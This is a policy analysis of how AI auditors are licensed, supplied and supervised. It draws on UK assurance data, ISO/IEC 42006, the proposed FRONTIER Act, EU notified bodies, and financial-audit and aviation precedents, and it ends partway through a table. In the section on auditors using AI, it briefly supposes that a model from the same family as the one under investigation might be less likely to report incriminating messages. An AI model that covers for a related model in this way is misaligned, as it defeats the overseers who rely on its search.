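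*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's technology department, DSIT, estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance goods and services in the UK. They employed an estimated 12,572 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is roughly their sales minus what they bought from other businesses.

| Kind of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers that also sell assurance | 225 |
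| Diversified firms | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that mainly assure their own AI | 33 |

This very broad definition covers training courses, advice and software tools as well as audits, and the largest group consists of companies that develop AI themselves. But it leaves out non-profits such as METR.

The 84 specialists produced about £360 million of the total, or £4.3 million each on average. Most are small, so a few larger companies probably produced much of that. An earlier government study found only 17 specialists in 2023. Specialists and AI developers together employed 96% of the workforce, so the other 215 firms had about 500 people between them, or two or three each on average. If the big accounting firms are in that group, their size is a poor guide to how many AI auditors they have.

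The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) also gives a much lower count of UK-based assurance firms, 161, and describes independent third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market. Its forecast of £18.8 billion of value added by 2035 is nearly three times DSIT's figure of £6.53 billion. The higher forecast assumes the main barriers to using AI disappear, while the lower one assumes growth continues at its recent rate.

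The number of audit firms does not measure their quality. The roadmap cites research suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could do harm. Prices for frontier audits are also uncertain, since Brundage and colleagues could offer only rough estimates.

### The entry test for certifiers

Bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, face the clearest entry test of any of these sellers. ISO published a companion standard for these bodies, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025 (ISO, 2025). NABCB, India's national accreditor, reproduces many of ISO/IEC 42006's clauses in its checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

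Under these clauses, a certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls the work an "inspection" or "assessment". It must carry insurance in proportion to its clients' turnover. Every auditor on a team must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and auditing, but the team can divide the technical knowledge of the client's business among its members. Together, they must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

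Testing the team as a whole is a sensible response to scarcity, because hardly anyone has expertise in machine learning, law, auditing and a field such as virology. But the standard leaves each certifier to define much of the competence its staff need. A certifier could therefore set low requirements, and the accreditor would have to catch the problem.

The supply of accredited certifiers has grown fairly quickly. In September 2025 UKAS, the UK's accreditation service, had seven certifiers close to accreditation and 12 more applications under way. BSI (2025) announced in November that it was the first to be accredited. ISOQAR had followed by March, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also announced its accreditation. In August 2026 UKAS accredited PECB (2026) to certify individual auditors and managers of AI systems.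 A year earlier, the roadmap had found no certificate of competence in AI assurance from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

These companies already certified other kinds of management system and had to add AI expertise. Their certificates cover how an audited company manages AI, but not whether its safety thresholds are sensible.

### Five developers and three auditors

If five very large developers each need two licensed assessments a year under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed market is ten reports a year. With three IVOs, two would have two clients each and the third would have one. An IVO that lost a client would lose half or all of its licensed work. By contrast, the 52 bodies that certify medical devices under current EU law have about 260 clients each on average.

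More IVOs would give developers more choice but would make each IVO more dependent on its clients. Suppose the smallest competent team has ten experts, each costing $500,000 a year, and spends another $3 million a year on computing and secure premises. Assume for simplicity that this $8 million would be enough to serve anywhere from one to five clients.

| Licensed IVOs | Clients each | Yearly cost per client | Work lost if one client leaves |
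|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.6 million | 20% |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | $8 million or $4 million | All or half |
| 5 | 1 | $8 million | All |

A single IVO would be cheapest and least dependent on any client, but officials could never realistically revoke its licence, because no other IVO could take over its clients. With three, they could revoke one licence only if the other two IVOs could take on the extra work. If an IVO with two clients lost its licence, the other two IVOs' combined clients would rise from three to five. That is two-thirds more work, and the next reports would be due within six months.

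The developers could afford even the most expensive arrangement, since $8 million is about 0.25% of yearly AI spending for a company at the bill's spending threshold. Finding 30 or 50 suitable experts who don't already work for a developer would be harder.

IVOs could also sell other work, such as auditing smaller developers' compliance or carrying out the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. This would make them less dependent on the big five, unless they sold it to the same five companies.

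### Experts with shares in the companies they examine

People who know how developers build frontier models often learned it by working for a developer, and many employees of AI companies receive part of their pay in shares. The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest, and would require independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", not only from the client.

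The exact rule on auditors' shareholdings matters a great deal when experts are scarce. Suppose there are five AI developers, and 60 people in the United States who could lead an assessment of biological risk from AI. Of these, 40 work for the developers, and 10 of the other 20 still hold shares in a developer that used to employ them. If the rule banned auditors from holding shares in the client, each of those 10 could still examine the other four developers. If it banned them from holding shares in any AI developer, only 10 people would be left in the pool.

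Under the narrower ban, an expert with shares in one developer could gain by being harsh on its rivals. Even so, it seems the better choice for ordinary staff if the IVO publishes their holdings. The person who signs the report could face the stricter ban, because an IVO needs only one or two people in that role. Experts may find it hard to sell their shares unless the company is listed.

Computing costs can also weaken an audit. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of computing. An auditor that charged $1 million and had to buy the same amount would spend about 40% of its fee on computing. It could save money by running fewer tests, or accept free credits from its client and become more dependent on that client.

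The UK roadmap reports that assurance firms struggle to get the information they need, because clients worry about confidentiality or have never recorded it in a usable form. It also reports that commercial incentives to invest in better methods are weak. These problems reinforce each other because an auditor with few clients cannot afford to build good tests and relies on the developer's own. Reports based on those tests give other companies little reason to buy an audit.

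### The cost of a registry and the yearly count of IVOs

In August 2025 the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that a state agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on a registry of auditors. This would pay for a public website, staff, data management and handling complaints. The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, which covered only audits that state law required.

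That version let the agency set fees high enough to recover its reasonable administrative costs. If 84 auditors enrolled, the number of specialist firms in the UK, each would pay roughly $60,000 to $120,000 a year. If only the 11 firms behind the New York bias audits enrolled, each would owe at least $450,000 a year. By comparison, an accredited food safety auditor pays the FDA $3,122. Fees of $60,000 or more would drive out most small auditors, so taxpayers would probably have to cover much of the cost, even though the state would not be testing auditors' competence.

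The FRONTIER Act would at least make a shortage of IVOs visible. GAO, Congress's audit agency, would have to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, whether they could meet demand and what kept others out. It would also assess their independence from the AI industry and recommend changes. The first report would be due a year after the Act became law. Writing the licensing rules could take half of that year, so the first report might cover very few IVOs.

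The same bill could create a shortage because of how it sets its deadline. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the one-year deadline for all five developers would start as soon as one licensed IVO had room for even one client. A developer that missed the deadline could face a fine, but would have a good excuse if no IVO had room. The Commerce Department would then come under strong pressure to license weak applicants. It would be safer to start the deadline only for as many developers as the licensed IVOs could serve.

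### Medical devices after the PIP fraud

The EU has already had a shortage of auditors, caused partly by stricter rules for them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. It announced its visits in advance, so PIP staff could hide the industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants, and courts spent years deciding who should compensate them.

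From 2013 the EU required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers, and sent joint teams of European and national officials to inspect the bodies themselves. Some bodies gave up the work or lost permission to do it, and the total number fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60 over about five years.

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 then made the remaining bodies apply again under stricter rules. The first succeeded in January 2019, about 14 months after applications opened, and only about 20 had succeeded by the time the regulation began to apply in May 2021. Meanwhile, manufacturers needed new certificates for thousands of devices already on sale.

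In 2023 the EU postponed the final deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for the rest. Some devices certified under the old rules may therefore still be on sale 11 years after the EU passed the new ones.

The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveyed notified bodies for the European Commission, shows how the queue developed.

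| | March 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies for devices and diagnostic tests | 39 | 53 |
| Applications for MDR certificates so far | 12,125 | 31,101 |
| Contracts signed with manufacturers | 7,970 | 21,791 |
| First-time MDR certificates issued | 2,910 | 9,259 |

By December 2025, the bodies had issued 17,161 certificates of all kinds and refused 944 applications. If each certificate settled one application, about 13,000 applications were still undecided or had been withdrawn. The figures are approximate because some bodies changed how they counted during this period, and the applications include changes to existing certificates.

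A lack of auditors no longer explains all of this. In the latest survey, 48 of the 52 medical-device bodies were accepting new clients, and 48 said manufacturers had asked to delay submitting their technical documents. The bodies have a reason to blame manufacturers, but they would be unlikely to accept new clients if they had no capacity.

Deadlines made the queue at notified bodies worse. To benefit from the postponement, manufacturers of older devices had to apply by late May 2024. Notified bodies received about 5,800 applications between the end of February and the end of June that year, and about 2,000 in the following four months. A postponement without intermediate steps can move the rush to a later date.

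### When strictness is worth a shortage

A strict entry test for auditors may be worth the delays it causes if the auditors who pass are good enough. Suppose ten products each contain a hidden fault. Auditors admitted under a lax test can examine all ten but find only 30% of the faults, so they catch three. Auditors admitted under a strict test find 80% of the faults in the products they examine but have time for only six, so they catch about five. The strict test catches more faults as long as its auditors can examine at least four products.

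In general, strictness pays when

share of products the strict auditors can cover × their detection rate > the lax auditors' detection rate

This calculation leaves out the products still in the queue. If the law keeps them off the market, people may have to do without a useful device. If it lets them on, customers face unknown risks, but at least they have no misleading certificate of safety to rely on. PIP's implants had one, which left its customers worse off in that respect.

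The comparison also helps to explain why the EU postponed its deadlines. Keeping thousands of older devices off the market could have harmed patients, so a shortage of auditors quickly became a reason to relax the law. The FRONTIER Act would not make developers wait for an IVO's approval before releasing a model, so a shortage of IVOs would delay scrutiny, and the public might never notice the delay.

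Strict entry tests also tend to favour large firms. The UK roadmap cites a survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. The survey found that certification took six months to a year on average, and that many firms decided against it because of the cost. If a licence for AI auditors took as long, a specialist firm with four employees might run out of money while waiting, whereas a large accounting firm could cover its costs from other work.

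### Assessors for American defence contractors

The US Defense Department faced a shortage of authorised assessors when it stopped relying on contractors to vouch for their own cybersecurity. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, many contractors that handle sensitive information need a certificate from an authorised outside assessor. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that about 76,600 companies would need one, but fewer than 100 assessment organisations were authorised in late 2025.

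A certificate lasts three years. If 100 organisations shared the work equally, each would have to assess about 255 companies a year, or roughly one every working day. The department therefore planned to introduce the requirement in stages between November 2025 and November 2028, starting mainly with self-assessment. It also lets assessment organisations start work before they have full international accreditation, which they must obtain within 27 months.

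These assessors check contractors against a published list of 110 security requirements. The work is demanding, but a course can teach it, so more courses will eventually produce more assessors. Auditing frontier AI requires perhaps a few dozen experts for a handful of companies, and nobody has settled what they should check, so a large training programme would do much less to relieve that shortage.

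### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

Most companies that sell high-risk AI in Europe will not need a notified body. The AI Act lets makers check their own compliance for systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. They can do the same for biometric systems, such as face recognition, only if they follow official EU standards or specifications in full. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. AI in a medical device or other regulated product needs a notified body's assessment if the law on that product already requires one.

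Delays in writing the standards increase demand for notified bodies, because makers of biometric systems cannot assess their own systems against standards that have not been written. Team-NB, the association of European notified bodies for medical devices, expects late standards to complicate assessments of medical AI too.

Under the EU AI Act, each member state chooses an authority to examine applicants and notify the Commission and the other states of those it approves. An applicant must show that it is competent and independent of the companies it will assess. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which tracks the Act, Cyprus gave this job to its Commissioner of Communications, who also supervises the market for AI systems. Finland divided its responsibilities under the Act among several authorities.

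Very few notified bodies, if any, were ready to assess AI under the Act in 2026. Team-NB says medical-device bodies may need a completely new designation to do so, and may not be able to apply until early 2027, after the EU and national governments have adopted the remaining rules. It had earlier warned that a shortage could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI, as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*.

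European Union legislators have since extended the deadlines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national systems for assessing compliance. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the deadline for standalone high-risk systems, which include biometric ones, moved by 16 months to December 2, 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved by a year, to August 2, 2028.

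Team-NB considers the extra year too short because governments had already let almost two years pass without setting up the procedures. Its members would earn fees from this work and benefit from an easier designation process, but the experience with medical devices supports its view. If applications open in February 2027 and the first approval again takes 14 months, it will come in April 2028. That would leave about four months to assess every medical AI system that needs a certificate. The deadline for biometric systems would pass before the first approval.

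The European Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as those of frontier developers, which notified bodies do not assess. It began doing so in August 2026, when it gained the power to demand access to the models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The unit needs the same kind of expert as an American IVO or a developer's own safety team.

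### Reserving auditors for the work that needs them

The quickest way to relieve a shortage of auditors is to require fewer audits. The Business Software Alliance argues that California should rely on risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves. Its members would prefer that, but the AI Act takes a similar approach for most high-risk systems, and the approach makes sense where mistakes are easy to notice and correct. It makes much less sense for the example developer, which set its own threshold.

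Phased deadlines help if each phase brings in no more companies than the auditors can handle. For example, the EU could apply its rules to makers of medical AI on different dates according to risk, and publish the length of the queue for audits every few months. With only five frontier developers, officials could phase in one every two months and finish within a year. An IVO could then apply what it learned from its first client to the next.

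### Provisional licences and subcontractors

A provisional licence, such as the defence programme's 27-month allowance, lets an auditor start work before it has passed every test. Officials learn much more about an auditor by watching it carry out an audit than by reading its application. UKAS took this more cautious approach with ISO/IEC 42001, sending assessors to watch applicants at work in Britain, the United States, China and India.

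For AI, a provisional IVO could take only one client, and a second team could repeat part of its first assessment. The licence should expire after perhaps two reports unless officials decide to make it permanent. If they had to act to end it, they might tolerate a mediocre IVO indefinitely, because its client would have no other auditor to turn to.

Subcontracting, which the FRONTIER Act allows, would let small specialists contribute. A group with expertise in biological weapons could assess the example developer's threshold while another firm checked the security of the developer's model weights.

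This makes better use of the available experts but does not create more of them. All three IVOs might hire the same group to test for biological-weapons risks. If its test missed a danger, all five developers could receive favourable reports with the same gap. A backcheck by another IVO would probably use the same group and miss the danger again. The Commerce Department would know from the IVOs' plans that they shared a subcontractor, and could require a different one for backchecks, if one exists.

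### Public money for training and tests

The British government has focused on developing the profession before licensing anyone. In its roadmap, it considered accrediting assurance firms and certifying their methods, but concluded that the market was too immature for either to work well. Services vary widely and standards are still developing, so an official mark could suggest agreement that does not exist. The government chose to start with the qualifications and conduct of individual auditors.

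A consortium chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing, began this work in June 2026. techUK, a technology trade association, leads the consortium's industry group. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills that different jobs need, and a map of the information auditors need from clients. A professional certificate may follow, probably for auditors first.

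The skills list should be useful. Research for the roadmap found that existing courses have little practical value for AI auditors and that relevant training is expensive, so firms mostly train their own staff. A small firm that pays for a year of training may then lose the employee to a developer that offers a much higher salary. Public grants could cover part of this cost if trainees promise to work in auditing for a few years.

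The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. Under the roadmap, applications were due to open in spring 2026, but techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for a late September event, still discussed what the fund should support "as it opens for applications". A new Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, is meant to give auditors more reliable ways to measure what AI systems do.

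£11 million spread across hundreds of firms would give each one little. The money would help frontier auditors more if it paid for things they could share, such as secure computers or a well-designed set of secret tests for biological-weapons risks. A new IVO could then enter the market without first spending millions of its own. Shared tests have the same drawback as shared subcontractors, so each IVO should still have to design some tests itself.

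### Auditors that use AI

AI may do more than any of these measures to help the existing experts get through more work. METR's three investigators needed it to search the records of OpenAI's agents. AI could also compare a developer's policies with its release logs, or draft new test questions for a biologist to review.

An auditor still needs to know how much the AI has missed. Suppose an AI searches a million log entries for signs that staff reran the example developer's biological-weapons test, and flags 1,000 of them. People can read all 1,000. To check the rest, they read a random sample of 500 unflagged entries and find nothing suspicious. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, they can then be about 95% confident that no more than 3 in 500, or 0.6%, of the unflagged entries are suspicious. But that could still leave about 6,000 suspicious entries among the 999,000 unflagged ones,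 and a single entry could be enough to prove that staff reran the test until the developer's model passed.

A larger sample would narrow the range, and a second model from a different company might catch what the first one missed. A model from the same family as the one under investigation, like the one METR used, might have the same blind spots or be less likely to report incriminating messages. An auditor could plant a few fake incriminating messages in a copy of the logs and count how many the model finds. This would take an expert a few hours and give the regulator a detection rate to compare between auditors.

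## Who supervises the auditors, and how supervision fails

Once a regulator has licensed an auditor, it has to find out whether the auditor does its job. Inspectors can read the files of past audits and question the people who did them. A second team can repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The regulator can also wait for complaints, which is cheap but works only if somebody who knows about a bad audit has a reason to complain. If the regulator finds a serious fault, it must be willing to punish the auditor.

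American financial auditing provides the most evidence on how well supervision of auditors works. Auditors of listed companies supervised each other until 2002 and have answered to a public inspector since.

### Enron and the end of self-regulation

Under the old system, each large accounting firm had another firm review its quality controls every three years. The profession's own association ran the programme. A Public Oversight Board monitored it, but the profession also funded the board.

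Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and in early 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters. That November Enron admitted overstating several years' profits by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

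At about the same time, Deloitte finished its peer review of Andersen and gave it a favourable report. Firms chose their own reviewers, and every large firm knew a rival would soon be reviewing it, so reviewers had little reason to be harsh.

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC, the stock market regulator, began asking questions. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm, which had once employed about 85,000 people.

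### What the new board does

In July 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints its five members, and only two of them may be accountants. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a fee, so it does not depend on the auditors for money.

Firms must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before they can audit a listed American company. Registration identifies the firms, but the board scrutinizes them mostly through later inspections. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

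Inspectors choose some of a firm's finished audits, read the working papers and interview the team. If they still suspect a fault after discussing it, they put it in writing and the firm can reply. The firm also sees a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to object before the board issues the final version.

The board can fine a firm, suspend it or revoke its registration, and can bar individuals. In 2024 it imposed its largest fine, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm after hundreds of staff cheated in training exams.

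Regular inspection doesn't guarantee that anyone will remove a bad auditor quickly. The board inspected BF Borgers every year. In 2024 the SEC effectively closed the firm's listed-company practice because of fraudulent audits, as Ho (2025) notes in *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement*. The SEC found that the firm's failings had by then affected more than 1,500 company filings.

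### How to read a deficiency rate

The most serious findings, in Part I.A of an inspection report, are that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Further work often confirms that the company's accounts were right, but it sometimes uncovers an error that the company has to correct.

Ho reports that the share of inspected audits with such a finding rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the "Big Four", the share was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021. The later figures come from Ho and from Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

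| Firm | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 17% | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 46% | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 30% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 9% | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 66% | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 31% | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The 39% deficiency rate for 2024 applies only to inspected audits and can't be generalized to all audits. Inspectors pick most audits because they look risky and only some at random, and within each audit they concentrate on the difficult parts. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the rate hard to interpret.

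Suppose a firm does 200 risky audits, of which 30% are deficient, and 800 routine ones, of which 5% are, so that 10% of all its audits are deficient. If inspectors choose 48 risky audits and 16 routine ones, they should find about 15 deficient audits out of 64, or 24%. If the next year they choose 16 risky audits and 48 routine ones, they should find about seven, or 11%. The measured rate falls by about half, although the quality of the firm's work has not changed.

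A regulator could avoid this problem by publishing separate results for the audits it chose at random. With only ten or so IVO reports a year under the FRONTIER Act, officials could inspect part of every one.

Other inspection results are mixed. The board's inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before (Bloomberg Government, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). A survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions found fewer problems than in 2014 but more inspected audits with at least one finding since 2022 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*).

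### Whether inspections make audits better

A falling deficiency rate can't show that inspections work, because firms may only be learning what inspectors look for. Researchers have looked for other evidence by studying where and when inspections began.

The board also inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some countries, including China, kept its inspectors out for years. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. The inspectable auditors warned more often that a client might fail and reported more material weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ from the others in other ways, but both groups of auditors worked for companies subject to American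 securities law.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) compared companies that came under the inspection regime at different dates, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended. Once companies came under the regime, their share prices responded more strongly to surprises in their profits, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more, though investors could be mistaken.

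In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) examined what auditors did after inspectors criticised them. Auditors with more deficiencies in their work on internal controls later failed more clients' controls and charged higher fees. The additional failures included clients whose accounts did contain errors, which suggests that the auditors were not just being overcautious.

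These studies are much more encouraging than those on entry requirements for accountants, which mostly found no effect on quality. They suggest that a government with a limited budget for supervising AI auditors should spend more of it on inspecting their work than on examining their applications. An AI inspector would have a harder job than an accounting inspector, who has detailed rules on what counts as enough evidence.

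### Criticisms that stay secret for a year

Inspectors also look for weaknesses in how the whole firm works, such as partners who don't supervise their teams properly. These criticisms go in Part II of the report. By law, the board can publish them only if the firm fails to deal with them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months.

This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems and makes it easier for them to discuss those problems frankly with inspectors. In 2024 the PCAOB ruled on 101 reports with such criticisms, and it says that in about 34% of cases the firm had left at least one criticism unresolved. In March 2026 the PCAOB (2026) acted on the threat and published further parts of an old report because the firm had missed the deadline.

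Clients and investors may rely on a badly run auditor for a year without knowing it, and they never find out if the firm reforms before the year ends.

A year of confidentiality would be far too long for AI. Suppose inspectors discover that an IVO never checks whether the model it tested is the model its client released. An IVO with two clients would file at least four more reports before anyone outside the government could learn of this. Under a better rule, the IVO would have perhaps 60 days before the finding became public, but its clients and the officials who read its reports would learn of it immediately.

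### The board in 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted two disclosure rules for audit firms. According to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2025), the rules would have required firms to disclose more about their fees, ownership and governance, submit financial statements, and confidentially report important events in their business. The FRONTIER Act would require much the same information from IVOs.

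The board's rules need the SEC's approval. The board adopted these two after Donald Trump had won the presidential election, which left little time to get that approval (Thomson Reuters, *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules*). It withdrew both on February 11, 2025 (SEC, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules*, 2025).

The House of Representatives then passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant. The publication also reports cuts of 9% to the board's budget and about 5% to its staff. The SEC replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, used to work for EY.

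A new PCAOB standard for audit firms' quality controls was due to take effect in December 2025. The board postponed it by a year (PCAOB, 2025), and in June 2026 it asked for comments on changing the standard before it took effect (PCAOB, *Supplemental Request for Comment*, 2026). In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

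Some changes, however, could strengthen supervision. Logothetis wants a permanent inspection programme for brokers' auditors by early 2027. In November the board set up five enforcement units, including one for the global firms and one for international work (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). It is too early to say whether the units will bring more cases.

### The fall from 20% to 8%

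The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in the new board's first reports on those firms. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's legal office, doubts that better auditing explains the whole drop. He calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that chance alone would produce such a fall about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%.

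Kramer also noticed that the four firms' reports had different dates, ranging from May 21 for Deloitte and KPMG to July 22 for EY, whose rate had fallen the most. A year earlier, all four reports had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed, and quotes lawyers at King & Spalding telling audit firms that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings.

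Kramer admits that this is speculation. EY attributes the lower rates to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the firms' own trade group, attributes them to meaningful progress in fixing earlier problems. Inspectors might also have chosen easier audits, and Kramer's calculation cannot rule that out.

Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps draft findings and firms' objections secret. A supervisor's favourable report on an auditor is therefore as hard for them to check as an auditor's favourable report on a company. The board could remove much of the doubt by publishing how many findings its inspectors proposed for each firm and how many remained in the final report. An AI licensing office could do this from the start without revealing anything about a client.

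### Money and staff as routes to capture

The PCAOB doesn't depend on auditors for its budget, but the SEC approves that budget and can cut it. A supervisor that doesn't rely on the industry's money can therefore still be weakened by politicians who share the industry's views.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would give its licensing office less protection. It would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Funding for supervising IVOs would apparently depend on what Congress chose to spend each year. In California, AB 1405 puts auditors' registration fees in a special fund. If 11 auditors paid equal fees, removing one would cut the fund's income by 9%, so the agency would have a small financial reason to keep a bad auditor on the list.

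People who move between the supervisor and the firms can do more damage. In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Others, including a board employee who was looking for a job at KPMG, passed on later lists. Senior KPMG staff used the lists to go back over the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. A KPMG partner who heard about this in 2017 alerted the firm's lawyers, and the firm told the regulators. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for the theft and for cheating in training exams.

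The inspections depended on surprise, so a few leaked pages were enough to defeat them. If AI inspectors looked at every IVO's work, nobody would gain by stealing a list of the audits to be inspected, but the inspectors would still have to keep secret which tests they planned to repeat.

Staff moves can create doubts even if nobody breaks a rule. Besides Logothetis, the PCAOB chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant came from EY. Kramer found no public statement on whether they had stayed out of decisions about EY's report, and notes that the ethics rules may have required the board's two officials to do so. A one-line statement of who had stepped aside would have answered the question. There is no evidence that any of these officials acted improperly.

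A ban on hiring from the industry would be too strict for AI, because few people outside it have the necessary knowledge. It would make more sense to bar former employees from working on their old company's files for two years and to publish a list of these restrictions.

### Boeing and dependence on the industry's knowledge

A supervisor can also come to rely on the companies it oversees because they know more than it does. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' own employees carry out some certification work on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

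The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. The software did this wrongly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a pilot in a 2012 Boeing simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt potential undue pressure. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

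Delegation made practical sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the FAA could not have checked every part itself. But the agency delegated so much that it no longer understood the system well enough to know what to ask. An IVO is at least a separate company, so its staff don't answer to the developer's managers. The licensing office could still end up like the FAA if nobody there had ever designed a test for biological-weapons risks, because it could order repeat assessments without knowing which conclusions needed rechecking.

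### Who writes the standards

An industry that controls the standards doesn't need to influence inspectors, since inspectors can only enforce what the standards require. Before 2003 the accountants' association wrote the standards that auditors had to follow. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave that power to the PCAOB.

California has left the question fairly open. SB 813, as posted on GovBuddy, requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards and on the criteria for designating IVOs. The groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, but the law sets no number for either. The agency must also consider standards that AI developers have published.

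Engineers who build these systems know which tests are feasible, so they should help write the rules. Including engineers from rival companies makes it harder for any one company to write rules that suit only itself. But the rivals share an interest in cheap audits, so the agency could limit the engineers' share of the seats, as Congress limited accountants' seats on the PCAOB, and publish any dissenting views.

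### Four firms and the limits of punishment

Andersen's end left four large accounting firms, which now audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. Few others can audit a multinational bank or oil company, and independence rules may exclude a firm that already sells the company consulting services. A large company looking for a new auditor may have only one or two real choices.

Having only four large accounting firms protects them from the heaviest penalties. In 2005 KPMG admitted helping wealthy clients evade tax and paid $456 million. Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal case if the firm met the terms of the agreement, and many observers concluded that the prosecutors did not want to risk leaving only three large firms.

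Regulators therefore need a penalty between a fine and closure. Germany's audit regulator imposed one in 2023 over EY's work for Wirecard, barring the firm's German business from taking on new listed and similar clients for two years. EY kept its existing clients, so no company suddenly lost its auditor, but the firm could not grow in its most prestigious line of work. A ban like this would suit IVOs well because officials could impose it even if there were only two or three, although it would hardly affect an IVO that already had all the clients it could handle.

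### What the AI laws provide

None of the American AI measures requires officials to inspect auditors' past work regularly.

| Measure | Routine inspection | Repeat testing | Complaints about auditors | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
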